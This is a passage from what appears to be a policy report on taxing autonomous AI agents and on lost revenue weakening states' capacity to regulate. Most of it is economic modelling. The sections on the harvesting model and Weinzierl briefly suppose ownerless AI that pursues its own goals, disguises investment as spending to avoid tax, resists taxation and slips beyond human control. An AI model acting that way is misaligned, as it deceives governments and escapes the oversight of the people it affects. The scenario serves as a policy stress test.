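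The objection about productivity applies to any tax that businesses pay on AI. Irwin and colleagues answer it with the business exemption and by delaying the tax until AI produces transformative growth or profits. They give the same answer to the argument that cheap AI should first spread as widely as possible. A delay would protect innovation, but the tax would raise nothing during the early job losses, and legislators would have to agree on what counts as transformative.

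Irwin and colleagues expect the United States or China to threaten countries that adopt a token tax, and suggest that a group of countries act together. Digital services taxes support both points, since Canada gave in to pressure when it acted alone and the EU is considering a joint tax. They reply that the cost of running the system would be small compared with the revenue governments stand to lose. A fairer comparison is with the revenue the tax would raise, which could be far less.

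### Taxing capital income instead

Gordon and Patel, of the Tax Policy Center in Washington, argue that a special AI tax can't both greatly reduce the use of AI and raise a lot of money, because reduced use leaves less to tax. They also worry about a "fiscal illusion", in which a narrow tax convinces people that Congress has fixed the budget.

They would tax capital income more effectively, whether or not it comes from AI. Their options include higher rates on corporate profits and capital gains, and an end to "step-up in basis", a rule that wipes out the taxable gain on shares when the owner dies. If an AI founder's shares rose from $1 million to $101 million before she died, her heirs could sell them the next day and nobody would owe income tax on the $100 million gain. If she had sold them herself, the tax at the top rate of 23.8 percent would have been $23.8 million.

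For the translation agent, raising the corporate rate from 21 to 28 percent would bring in another $42,000, about as much as a 10 percent token tax. The increase would raise nothing from an agent that was losing money. Switching to an open model wouldn't avoid it, but moving the profit to Bermuda might.

This seems to conflict with Korinek and Lockwood's advice not to tax the normal return to capital, but both sides want to tax rent, and Gordon and Patel also mention a broad consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a tax can fall only on rent if companies write off investments immediately but can't deduct interest. American companies can now write off equipment immediately, but they can still deduct much of their interest. If the deployer had borrowed the $500,000 to build the agent at 8 percent, deducting the interest would save it $8,400 a year in tax. Ending the deduction for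 investments that a company has already written off would remove a subsidy without taxing the return needed to make an investment worthwhile.

Holtz-Eakin thinks Congress won't raise taxes on capital gains, and a national VAT would be unpopular too. A token tax has a more appealing target, which may explain why politicians keep proposing it even though it would probably raise much less revenue.

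## Agents that reinvest everything they earn

An agent that reinvests everything it earns can pay very little tax without hiding income or moving to a tax haven. Taxes on profit let a business deduct its costs, and consumption taxes raise money only when a person buys something for personal use. If an agent spends all its income on more computing, it may have no taxable profit, and buying computing for a business doesn't count as consumption. Human businesses reinvest too, but their owners usually want to spend some of the money eventually, while an agent with no owner might keep reinvesting indefinitely.

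### Five years without a taxable profit

Suppose an American corporation owns the translation agent, and every year the agent spends its $600,000 profit on servers. The servers are for a second service, dubbing videos, which won't have customers until the sixth year. Until then, sales stay at $1,000,000 and the computing bill for translations stays at $400,000.

Quartz reports that servers qualify for the full write-off under the 2025 tax law, so the company can deduct their whole price at once. The table compares this with a slower rule that spreads each deduction evenly over five years. The comparison assumes the company has savings to pay any tax.

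| Year | Servers bought so far | Tax with immediate write-off | Tax with five-year write-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $600,000 | $0 | $100,800 |
| 2 | $1,200,000 | $0 | $75,600 |
| 3 | $1,800,000 | $0 | $50,400 |
| 4 | $2,400,000 | $0 | $25,200 |
| 5 | $3,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $0 | $252,000 |

If the company had kept its profit as cash, it would have owed $126,000 a year in corporate tax, or $630,000 over the five years. Instead it has bought $3 million of servers and paid no corporate tax.

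Renting the extra computing would usually have the same effect, because a business normally deducts the cost of a service in the year it uses the service. US regulations on digital transactions classify any cloud transaction as a service, according to JD Supra's *IRS Issues Final Digital Content and Cloud Transaction Regulations*. These regulations apply only to a limited list of tax provisions, most of them international, according to Grant Thornton, but the ordinary rules for business costs lead to much the same result.

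Governments would still collect some tax from the business. Private customers in countries with a 20 percent VAT would still pay $200,000 a year in VAT on the translations. The company that makes the servers would also owe $31,500 in tax on its own profit if that profit were 25 percent of the $600,000. Almost all the revenue would disappear only if the suppliers also reinvested everything and the customers were other agents doing the same, so that no person ever bought the final product.

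### What large companies already do

Companies that reinvest their earnings already pay much less than the 21 percent federal corporate income tax rate. Gardner (2026), in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*, adds up figures from the annual reports of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla. Together, the four companies reported $315 billion of US profits for 2025 and paid 4.9 percent of it in that tax. At 21 percent, they would have paid $51 billion more.

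Faster write-offs explain only part of that difference, but Meta reported that they cut its federal tax by $5 billion, according to Quartz. ITEP, the research group that published Gardner's figures, examined 88 profitable companies that paid no federal income tax for 2025 and found that write-offs for investment had helped more than half of them. By October 2026 ITEP had counted 114 such companies.

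Amazon answered this kind of criticism by saying that the faster write-offs are a short-term benefit and don't change the tax it ultimately pays, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Leverages New Tax Laws to Fuel AI Buildout*. That is correct for any single server, because a company that deducts the full price this year has nothing left to deduct next year.

In theory, the government doesn't lose by waiting. Suppose the translation company reinvests $600,000 and all the returns on it at 8 percent a year, then pays everything out after five years. It would have about $882,000 and owe about $185,000 in tax. At an interest rate of 8 percent, that tax is worth the same as $126,000 today.

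But a company that keeps growing has new deductions every year, so it can postpone the tax for as long as it grows, and the government needs money in the meantime. Amazon and Meta also have hundreds of thousands of employees who pay tax on their wages, and shareholders who may pay tax on dividends and on gains when they sell. A company with no employees and no shareholders would generate neither wage taxes nor shareholder taxes.

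### What existing law can do about it

The usual protection is capitalization, which requires a business to spread the cost of a long-lasting asset over several years instead of deducting it at once, as in the table's five-year write-off. It works best on a company growing quickly, because the deductions lag behind the spending. If profit and spending both grew by 20 percent a year, about 28 percent of the profit would remain taxable every year, and the tax would be about 6 percent of profit. Congress could bring this rule back for equipment, but it would also discourage investment by every other company.

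Some capitalization rules are still in force. Under the IRS's guide for corporations, new businesses must capitalize their start-up costs, apart from a limited deduction. The dubbing service might count as a new business, though the company would argue that it was expanding an existing one. Companies must also deduct the cost of foreign research over 15 years. If the agent spent its $600,000 on developing a new model in Finland, and the IRS treated that as foreign research, the company could deduct only about $20,000 in the first year and would owe about $122,000 in tax. It could avoid the 15-year rule by renting computers in Ohio instead, because the rule covers only research done abroad.

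The United States also has a 15 percent minimum tax based on the profits that companies report to their shareholders. It applies only to companies that average more than $1 billion of profit a year, and they can still use the faster write-offs for equipment.

The accumulated earnings tax also seems designed for a company that never pays anything out. It takes 20 percent of the profits a corporation keeps beyond the reasonable needs of its business, on top of the ordinary corporate tax. It is meant to stop owners from leaving money in a company to avoid tax on dividends. Most companies can keep $250,000 without justifying it.

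The accumulated earnings tax could be effective against an agent that let money pile up in the bank. The translation company would keep $474,000 a year after corporate tax. If it had no use for the money, it would owe another $44,800 in the first year and $94,800 in each later year, for a total of $424,000 over five years.

The Tax Adviser's *A resurgence of the accumulated earnings tax?* (2022) explains that the IRS usually begins by estimating how much the business needs to cover one operating cycle, the time from paying for supplies to collecting from customers. If the translation agent's cycle lasted a month, it would need about $33,000 in cash. The company would then have to show "specific, definite, and feasible plans" for any money it kept beyond that, ideally written down before the IRS asks. An agent could easily produce such plans, and they would be genuine if it spent the money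 as planned.

The accumulated earnings tax would not apply to an agent that buys servers, for several reasons:

- The calculation starts from taxable income, as Tax Notes' *Sec. 535 Accumulated taxable income* shows. A company that has deducted everything has no taxable income to start from.
- Growth is a good reason to keep profits. A Treasury regulation reproduced by FindLaw lists "bona fide expansion of business" among the acceptable grounds.
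- The tax applies only to a corporation used to avoid income tax on shareholders, according to Tax Notes' *Sec. 532 Corporations subject to accumulated earnings tax*. A company with no members, like the ones Bayern described, has no shareholders whose tax it could be avoiding.

### When AI absorbs most of what it produces

Everything described so far could happen to an ordinary company in 2026. Korinek and Lockwood's main advice, to rely on consumption taxes as wages shrink, assumes that people still do most of the consuming. In the second stage of their analysis, they ask what a government could tax if autonomous AI systems produced most of the economy's output and used most of it to build more data centers, power plants and other AI. They call this scenario "only a hypothetical" and use it as a stress test for tax systems.

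Korinek and Lockwood describe two ways that nearly all AI income could end up being reinvested. A few people might own nearly all AI and already have so much that they reinvest almost everything. Or the AI systems might pursue goals of their own that require ever more resources. In either case, wages are negligible and human consumption is a small part of the economy, so the remaining option is to tax the AI's capital. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing it to harvesting a growing forest. If people cut too much now, they will have fewer trees later, but if they never cut any, the forest is no use to them.

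### The harvesting model

The model has one AI entity, which owns all the capital, and one representative human, who owns nothing and lives on tax revenue. The example values below match a case that Korinek and Lockwood work out.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K | The AI's capital at the start of the year | $100 |
| A | What each dollar of capital becomes by the end of the year, including the capital that hasn't worn out | 1.25 |
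| γ | How much the AI values spending next year compared with this year | 0.96 |
| β | How much people value consumption next year compared with this year | 0.96 |
| τ | The tax rate | To be found |

The AI's $100 becomes $125. The AI spends some of this on its own goals. The government can't tax that spending, and people don't benefit from it. The government then takes a share τ of what is left, people consume the revenue, and the AI keeps the remainder as its capital for the next year.

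Both the AI and the human have logarithmic preferences, which means that doubling what they spend is worth the same to them whether they start rich or poor. Korinek and Lockwood find the best constant tax rate as follows:

1. The AI spends the share 1 − γ of its resources every year, whatever the tax rate. A higher tax makes saving less rewarding, which is a reason to spend more now, but it also makes the AI poorer, which is a reason to spend less. With logarithmic preferences the two effects cancel out. In the example the AI spends 4 percent of $125, or $5, and $120 is left. In symbols, γAK is left.
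2. People therefore receive τγAK, and the AI begins the next year with (1 − τ)γAK.
3. After t years, the AI's capital has grown to K₀[(1 − τ)γA]ᵗ, where K₀ is the capital it started with.
4. The government adds up the logarithm of people's consumption in every year, multiplying each year's value by βᵗ because people care less about later years. Leaving out everything that doesn't depend on the tax rate, it has to maximize ln(τ)/(1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)².
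5. The first term rises with the tax rate, because people get a larger share every year. The second falls, because the capital grows more slowly. The total is highest where (1 − β)/τ = β/(1 − τ), which gives **τ = 1 − β**.

If β is 0.96, the best rate is 4 percent. The AI's productivity and goals drop out of the answer.

The 4 percent tax applies to the whole stock of capital, not just the year's profit, so its rate can't be compared directly with a 21 percent corporate tax. In the example, the tax is 4 percent of $120, or $4.80. The AI has gained $20 that year after its own spending, so the government takes 24 percent of the gain.

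### Why patience lowers the rate

A patient society has a β close to 1, so the tax rate, 1 − β, is small. If β were 0.99, the rate would be 1 percent. People who care almost as much about the distant future as about today would rather let the capital grow and take a small share of a much larger amount later.

The table shows the choice for AI capital of $1,000,000 that would grow by 20 percent a year without tax.

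| | 4 percent tax | 12 percent tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue in the first year | $48,000 | $144,000 |
| Yearly growth after tax | 15.2% | 5.6% |
| Revenue 30 years later | $3,350,000 | $740,000 |

The lower tax brings in less than the higher tax every year until the 13th year after the first payment, then more every year after that. Someone who expects to live another ten years and cares only about their own lifetime would choose the higher tax.

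### When people want a steadier income

Logarithmic preferences make the mathematics simple, but Korinek and Lockwood consider another case more realistic. They add σ, which measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another when waiting pays more. The best rate becomes:

τ = 1 − β^σ(γA)^(σ−1)

γA is still what each dollar of the AI's capital becomes after the AI's own spending and before tax. If the formula gives a rate below 0 or above 100 percent, the government should choose 0 or 100 percent, whichever is closer. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − β. When σ is below 1, people prefer a fairly steady standard of living. If AI capital is growing quickly, they will be much richer later, so they should take more of that capital now.

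With β at 0.96, σ at 0.5 and γA at 1.2, the best tax rate is 1 − √(0.96/1.2), or about 11 percent. This tax takes about $12.70 of the $20 gain in the earlier example, and the AI's capital still grows by about 7 percent. The next table applies the formula to other growth rates.

| Growth of AI capital before tax | Best rate if σ = 1 | Best rate if σ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
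| 20% | 4.0% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 20.0% |

Korinek and Lockwood emphasize that human patience determines the tax, which holds in the simple version of their model. In the version they find more realistic, patience matters less than how fast the AI's capital grows. With σ at 0.5 and growth of 20 percent, raising β, which measures patience, from 0.96 to 0.99 lowers the best tax rate only from 10.6 to 9.2 percent. Nobody knows how fast the AI's capital would grow.

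### From the model to an actual tax

For the translation agent, a 4 percent tax on everything it has accumulated would be $24,000 in the first year and $120,000 in the fifth, if the servers kept their value. The fifth payment is close to the $126,000 of corporate tax that the company avoids by reinvesting. Servers lose value quickly, so the tax would be lower in practice.

Korinek and Lockwood think the corporate tax could be the starting point for a harvesting tax, because it already applies to legal entities that aren't human. But it lets companies deduct investment and interest, which largely exempts the normal return, and a harvesting tax would have to include that return. They would also tax economic rent separately, at up to nearly 100 percent, for example with a windfall tax on returns above a set level. They mostly reject taxes on computing power and robots for now, but think these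 would become useful in this second stage if applied to the AI's own machines.

There are partial precedents. Many American counties tax business equipment every year on its value, although some exempt data centers. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets each year. This rule is close to another of Korinek and Lockwood's results, that a nonprofit running such an AI for people's benefit should spend the share 1 − β of its resources on people each year and reinvest the rest.

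The model leaves out most of the practical difficulties. A county can look up the price of a server, but a translation model that the agent trained itself has no market price. The model also has only one government. If there were several, the agent could move its capital to a country that didn't harvest it, and software is much easier to move than a forest. Finally, the AI in the model never disguises investment as spending on its own goals, but a real agent would have an obvious reason to, because the government taxes only what the agent invests.

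### Would the AI agree to pay?

Matthew Weinzierl (2025), an economist at Harvard Business School, commented on a draft of Korinek and Lockwood's paper. His *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* distinguishes a version of the second stage in which people are still in charge of the AI from one in which they are not.

If they aren't, he doesn't see why the AI would "allow" anyone to tax it. He accepts that the harvesting calculation might be right if taxation were still possible, but he suspects it wouldn't mean much once AI had gone so far beyond human control. In the model, the AI can't refuse the tax, though it would have a reason to, since the tax slows the growth of its capital and leaves it less to spend on its own goals.

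This objection is serious when the AI pursues its own goals, but it doesn't apply when a few very rich people own the AI, because a government can tax those people or their companies. In the many cases between these two, the AI has no owner but still depends on suppliers that a government can order to cut it off. The threat of being cut off would weaken as AI systems came to run more of the power plants and factories themselves.

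Weinzierl is less worried than Korinek and Lockwood, provided people are still in charge. He argues that in a world of such abundance, it would matter little if a tax on capital discouraged some investment. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits, even though economic theory often advises against taxing capital.

His reason is that taxes, besides raising money, help people accept the political and economic system as legitimate. He thinks this benefit could far outweigh the lost investment. If voters already want the owners of capital to pay tax, they would probably insist on it once the owners of AI had gained so much.

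Weinzierl doesn't measure the benefit. Countries do tax capital, but that is weak evidence for it, since they may do so mainly because rich people can afford to pay, or because an owner could otherwise relabel a salary as profit. Still, his argument helps us judge companies that reinvest today. An economist can show that a company with $3 million of servers and no tax bill has only postponed its tax, but that may not satisfy a translator who paid tax on her wages every year and lost her job to the company's agent.

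## What lost revenue would do to a state's ability to regulate

A government that loses tax revenue can still pass laws about AI, but it may find them harder to enforce. It could have less money for inspectors and know less about who earns what. It might also become less responsive to voters who no longer pay much tax, or give in when a large company threatens to leave. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and the effect on responsiveness to voters would arise only if the state taxed AI successfully.

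### Fiscal and legal capacity

In *State Capacity, Conflict and Development* (2009), the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson define state capacity as a state's ability to implement a range of policies. Historical sociologists such as Charles Tilly had used the term for the power to raise revenue. Besley and Persson widened it to include the power to enforce contracts and regulate markets.

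Their model has two kinds of capacity. Fiscal capacity, such as a staff of competent tax auditors, limits the tax rate a government can actually collect. Legal capacity, such as courts and property registers, limits how well it can support private markets. A government inherits both and has to spend money now to have more of either later.

Under most conditions, each kind makes the other more worthwhile. Better courts raise incomes, so the same tax rate brings in more money. A government that can tax also gets a share of any income that better courts create. In the model, each extra dollar of private income that comes from better law is worth this much to the government:

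1 + τ(λ − 1)

Here, τ is the tax rate the government can collect, and λ is the value of a dollar in public hands relative to one in private hands. If λ is 1.5 and τ is 30 percent, the extra dollar is worth $1.15. If untaxed agents reduced τ to 20 percent, the dollar would be worth $1.10. With these invented numbers, a state that lost a third of its ability to tax would gain only about 4 percent less from improving its laws. If λ were 3, it would gain about 12 percent less.

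The model gives a reason to expect weaker taxation to lead to weaker regulation, but the effect could be small. The data are inconclusive. Countries that collect more income tax also tend to be richer and have more developed credit markets, but Besley and Persson caution that history and institutions may explain all three. Legal capacity in their model also makes private business more productive, but a rule that forces an AI company to test its product may reduce the company's profit, so the government might gain no tax revenue from enforcing it.

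### Money for regulators

The US government body that assesses the safety of new AI systems gets $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The body, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

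A House bill would write the center into law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need. The think tank IFP puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes part of a federal technology loan. The British figures come from the science ministry's spending plans (DSIT, 2025).

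| Budget for testing AI | Amount per year |
| --- | --- |
| US center, 2026 appropriation | $10 million |
| US center, 2026, including the loan | About $15 million |
| US center under the House bill | $20 million |
| Least the US center needs, in IFP's estimate | $26 million |
| What the bill's sponsor expects it to need | Close to $100 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025–26 | £66 million |
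| UK AI Security Institute, planned for 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60 million |

The industry spends far more than the center does. American net imports of large computers, at the $450 billion a year mentioned earlier, equal the center's annual budget about every 12 minutes.

But these budgets are tiny compared with tax revenue. The federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year, and the center gets about $2 of every $1 million. The five-point fall in the labour share considered earlier would cost the government about $105 billion a year. That is about a thousand times the $100 million Obernolte thinks the center needs, but Congress could still find that amount in the remaining trillions.

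The size of the center's budget is therefore a political choice. Its appropriation stayed the same in 2026 as in the two previous years, although federal revenue grew. President Trump's proposed budget for 2027 would cut spending on standards, cybersecurity and tax enforcement while increasing it for AI and quantum research, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). The main civilian cybersecurity agency would lose about $707 million. No collapse in revenue forced these proposed cuts, and Congress may change them.

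Lost revenue would do more harm to the larger institutions that enforcement depends on, such as courts, prosecutors and the tax authority. It could also make experts harder to hire. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official, told Congress that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. A government short of money would struggle to justify matching those salaries.

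### A tax that pays for oversight

Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen of Carnegie Mellon University argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that governments should make the AI industry pay for its own supervision. Companies can pay for their own compliance, but no company will fully fund the public agencies, incident reports and independent tests that make enforcement credible. A tax on the sector could bring in money every year, whereas annual appropriations depend on political priorities.

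A tax of only 0.1 percent on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise the $100 million that Obernolte has in mind. The Casar bill's starting rate would raise $3 billion from the same revenue, although that bill spends the money on jobs.

Faivre and Cen point to tobacco, where fees from manufacturers help pay for regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. They also note that a tax can pass the US Senate by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other laws need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But reconciliation generally excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget, so Congress could probably use it to pass the tax but not the safety rules that the tax would help enforce.

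The money would reach the regulator only if the law set it aside for that purpose, as Faivre and Cen acknowledge. Even dedicated funding doesn't fully protect an agency. In April 2025 the Trump administration removed the head of the FDA's tobacco center and cut its staff, even though industry fees fund the center.

A regulator funded by a share of AI sales would also lose money whenever it kept a product off the market. Charging each large developer a fixed fee would reduce that conflict of interest. Neither funding method would collect anything from agents without owners, so the companies that comply would pay for the search for those agents.

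### What tax records tell the state

A government learns from tax returns who is in business and on what scale, and some AI laws depend on that information. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer with a turnover of €2 billion hid half of it, the maximum fine would fall from €60 million to €30 million.

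A company that size has auditors and investors, so it would struggle to hide €1 billion. Faivre and Cen add that tax authorities already hold records on many AI companies and can check new filings against them. Income is more likely to go undetected when a small agent takes payment in cryptocurrency.

Investigators often trace payments to find the person behind a business, and they can sometimes prosecute that person for evading tax. In 1931 federal prosecutors convicted the gangster Al Capone of tax evasion because they couldn't prove his violent crimes. If an ownerless translation agent began selling forged medical certificates, investigators would have no tax return to examine and perhaps no person to charge.

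Still, AI regulators don't rely much on tax records. American law keeps tax returns confidential, with limited exceptions, so a safety agency usually can't read them. It learns more about a dangerous model by testing it or by requiring the developer to report accidents.

Hidden income could do more damage to economic statistics. The US government uses tax data to estimate business profits, for example. If agents' hidden income made up a large share of the country's total, official figures would understate profits and overstate the share of income that goes to workers. Congress might then underestimate how many workers machines had replaced. Agents' hidden income is far too small to have that effect now.

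### Rulers who need taxpayers

Tilly argued that rulers who relied on their people for taxes and soldiers had to give them something in return, and that this helped make governments more responsive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies the idea to AI. Governments pay for schools partly because educated people produce more and pay more tax. If AI systems came to produce much of the economy's output and tax revenue, a government would have less reason to invest in people.

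Kulveit and colleagues see taxes as one of three ways states depend on their citizens. States also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and officials and judges, who interpret the law with some discretion. AI could replace people in those roles too. A government with automated police might be able to stop a protest before it had any effect, which would weaken protest as a last resort for people with no economic power.

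The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes a similar argument about governments and companies. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and leave much of the population poor. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives mainly on income from such resources instead of its citizens' taxes.

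Drago and Laine expect AI to create a stronger version of the curse. Oil eventually runs out, which gives a ruler some reason to develop the rest of the economy, and people have to work on the wells. Neither is necessarily true of AI. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. They would see signs of the curse in a country that got as large a share of its revenue from AI companies as these two get from oil.

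The rentier problem arises when the state collects so much from AI companies, or owns so much of them, that it can do without taxes on people. This is almost the opposite of the worry that agents will escape tax, because a state that couldn't tax agents would still need money from human workers and so would have a reason to keep them educated and employed. A harvesting tax or a large public stake could therefore solve the revenue problem but create the rentier problem.

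### What happened in oil states

Oil money has affected countries very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

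Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend money on welfare when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine find little reassurance in this, because a ruler can later withdraw the welfare, and better surveillance would give him less reason to fear a revolt.

Irwin and colleagues, who proposed the token tax, use the same analogy but treat oil states as more alike than they are. They say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. They also argue that governments should pass a token tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense if governments are about to lose that incentive, but the tax would also make them more dependent on AI revenue.

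Scholars disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Their method accounts for the possibility that a country was undemocratic long before it found oil, which simpler comparisons can miss. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep most of the profit.

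If Andersen and Ross are right, what matters is how much of the money the government controls. This makes the comparison with AI more plausible, but only for a government that owns AI companies or taxes them heavily.

Norway is the best-known exception to the curse. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each resident, and the country remains one of the most democratic in the world. It was a stable democracy with honest officials before it discovered oil. A study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not.

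### Would voters lose their influence?

Most of the countries that have large AI industries or are likely to tax them heavily are established states. Many already have elections, courts and a free press, as Norway did when it found oil. Drago and Laine respond that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the 19th year in a row.

The treatment of pensioners also suggests that governments don't look after only the people who fund them. Retired people in rich countries typically receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet politicians are very reluctant to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. But pensioners paid tax when they worked, and today's workers expect to retire one day, so people who had never had a job might get less sympathy.

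A government that relies on VAT can still raise revenue when few people work, as long as people can afford to buy things. But if their money came from public payments, the government would only be collecting part of what it had paid out.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes an unlikely but very harmful outcome, or tail risk, in which the rich and powerful no longer need other people's work and dismantle public education and other 20th-century reforms. He recommends competition policy as a critical defense, since a few dominant AI companies would otherwise gain political power along with their market power.

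A milder version is easier to believe. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, warns that a government funded by a few technology companies might respond more to them than to the public. Such a government could still hold elections and pay pensions but hesitate to ban a profitable product. This could happen long before schools lost their funding.

### The threat to leave

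A company that pays a large share of a country's taxes can also threaten to leave. Some people and businesses do move for tax reasons. *Taxing Matters* (Metcalfe, 2025) describes research on American inventors since the 1930s, which found that states with higher personal taxes, and especially higher corporate taxes, lost innovation to states with lower taxes. The most successful inventors were highly mobile.

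Governments also have some reason to think competing for companies works. *Competitiveness of the tax system* (2026) covers 23 European economies from 2014 to 2024. A one-point improvement in a country's score for corporate taxes was associated with about 0.16 percentage points of additional growth over three years, and no other part of the tax system had a significant effect. Part of that growth may have come at the expense of neighboring countries, in which case no country would gain much if they all cut their corporate taxes.

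Taxing capital can be costly even if nobody leaves. Dorrell cites researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) who modeled a 15 percent tax on capital income in Britain. In their model, the tax reduced inequality, but households lost more than twice as much income as it raised.

Decades of tax competition between countries have lowered corporate tax rates much more than corporate tax revenue. The global average rate fell from about 40 percent in 1980 to below 25 percent now. Yet corporate tax rose from roughly 9 percent of the average OECD country's tax revenue in 1965 to 11.9 percent in 2023. Governments removed some deductions as they cut rates, profits grew in many countries, and more businesses became corporations. Revenue might have been higher still without the competition.

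How much revenue a country gains or loses by raising its tax rate depends on how much less profit companies then report. World Commerce Review's *Balancing profit shifting and investment* puts the usual estimate from company data at a fall of a little over 1 percent for each percentage point added to the rate. If companies report $100 billion at a 25 percent rate, the government collects $25 billion. At 26 percent they would report about $99 billion, and the government would collect about $25.7 billion. It would lose revenue only if reported profit fell by about 4 percent or more.

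Studies of whole countries find much larger responses. According to the same article, this is partly because the company studies ignored the many multinationals that shift all their profits out of high-tax countries. A company run by agents could easily become one of them.

Moving abroad protects a company less from regulation than from tax on profits, because many rules depend on where the customer is. The EU's AI Act, for example, also covers AI that foreign companies sell in the EU, so a company that moved its headquarters out of Europe would still have to comply unless it gave up its European customers. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

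Smaller countries have less to bargain with. A company could withdraw its AI service from a country of three million people and lose only a small share of its sales, while local businesses that rely on the service might press their government to back down.

### The 12.75 percent threshold

A state that collects very little tax may be unable to build the institutions it needs. In *Tax Capacity and Growth*, Gaspar, Jaramillo and Wingender (2016) looked for a level of taxation at which economic growth speeds up. They found one at about 12.75 percent of GDP, using data on 139 countries from 1965 to 2011. After ten years, a country just above this threshold had 7.5 percent more GDP per person than one just below it. Data on 30 advanced economies from 1800 to 1980 gave a similar threshold.

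In *State Capacity, Institutions and Growth*, Bellon and Warwick (2025) repeated the exercise for the IMF with 150 countries that don't depend heavily on natural resources. They put the threshold at about 10 percent of GDP. This is lower than the earlier estimate mainly because many governments had since revised their GDP figures upward, which makes the same tax revenue a smaller share. Countries that crossed the threshold grew by about 10 percentage points more over a decade.

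The new study also followed each country over time. Countries that crossed the revenue threshold had not been growing faster beforehand than those that stayed below it, so their later gains are less likely to reflect an existing advantage. But the gains went to countries that kept their revenue above the threshold and improved their financial systems and the effectiveness of their governments. Where revenue soon fell back, the extra growth was brief and statistically insignificant.

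It is therefore hard to say how much of the growth came from tax revenue. *Political Institutions, State Building, and Tax Capacity* (2016), a companion to the original study, examined Spain, China, Colombia and Nigeria and concluded that better tax collection was part of a deeper process of building a state. Bellon and Warwick interpret their results with a model in which taxes pay for institutions, which make it possible to collect taxes. In this model, a small increase in revenue fades, but a large enough one continues.

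Neither study shows what happens to a rich country whose revenue falls. The United States collects 25.6 percent of GDP in tax and would have to lose about three fifths of that to reach 10 percent. Losing all personal income tax and social security contributions, without replacing them, would leave it with about 9 percent and the average OECD country with about 17 percent. No forecast discussed here comes close to a loss that large, and a country with working courts and trained auditors wouldn't lose them as soon as its revenue fell below 10 percent of GDP.

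### Which countries have most to lose

The threshold matters more to a country already near it. The table shows the effect of losing revenue worth 1 percent of GDP. In the table, a country that collects 12 percent of GDP in revenue represents a poorer one with a weak tax authority.

| | United States | OECD average | Country near the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax revenue before the loss, % of GDP | 25.6 | 33.7 | 12.0 |
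| Tax revenue after the loss, % of GDP | 24.6 | 32.7 | 11.0 |
| Share of tax revenue lost | 3.9% | 3.0% | 8.3% |

Poorer countries usually collect less tax from wages, partly because many people work for cash or for themselves. They would lose less wage tax if agents replaced workers. However, they would have difficulty taxing the income that replaced those wages, especially if a foreign company earned it. Kenya can demand 3 percent of a foreign agent's sales, but it has to find the seller first. Korinek and Lockwood advise governments to build up their tax administrations (Global Government Forum, *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank*, 2026). This is easier for a country that already has auditors to train.

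Countries that rely on wage taxes and buy their AI from abroad, as much of Europe does, could lose that revenue while the profits go abroad. Greece and Slovakia looked particularly exposed in the European projections described earlier, but both have VAT and competent tax authorities, so they could recover some of the loss from consumers.

The United States depends even more on taxes on people's incomes, but it is home to many of the companies that would earn the profit. If it lost revenue, that would be mainly because Congress had chosen to tax those companies lightly. This choice is harder for a country that depends on tax revenue from machines. *Capital Intensity and Corporate Burden Tax* (2025) links high capital per worker to lower corporate tax bills in six European countries, although a simpler estimate in the same paper shows the opposite.

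### Why the damage might be small

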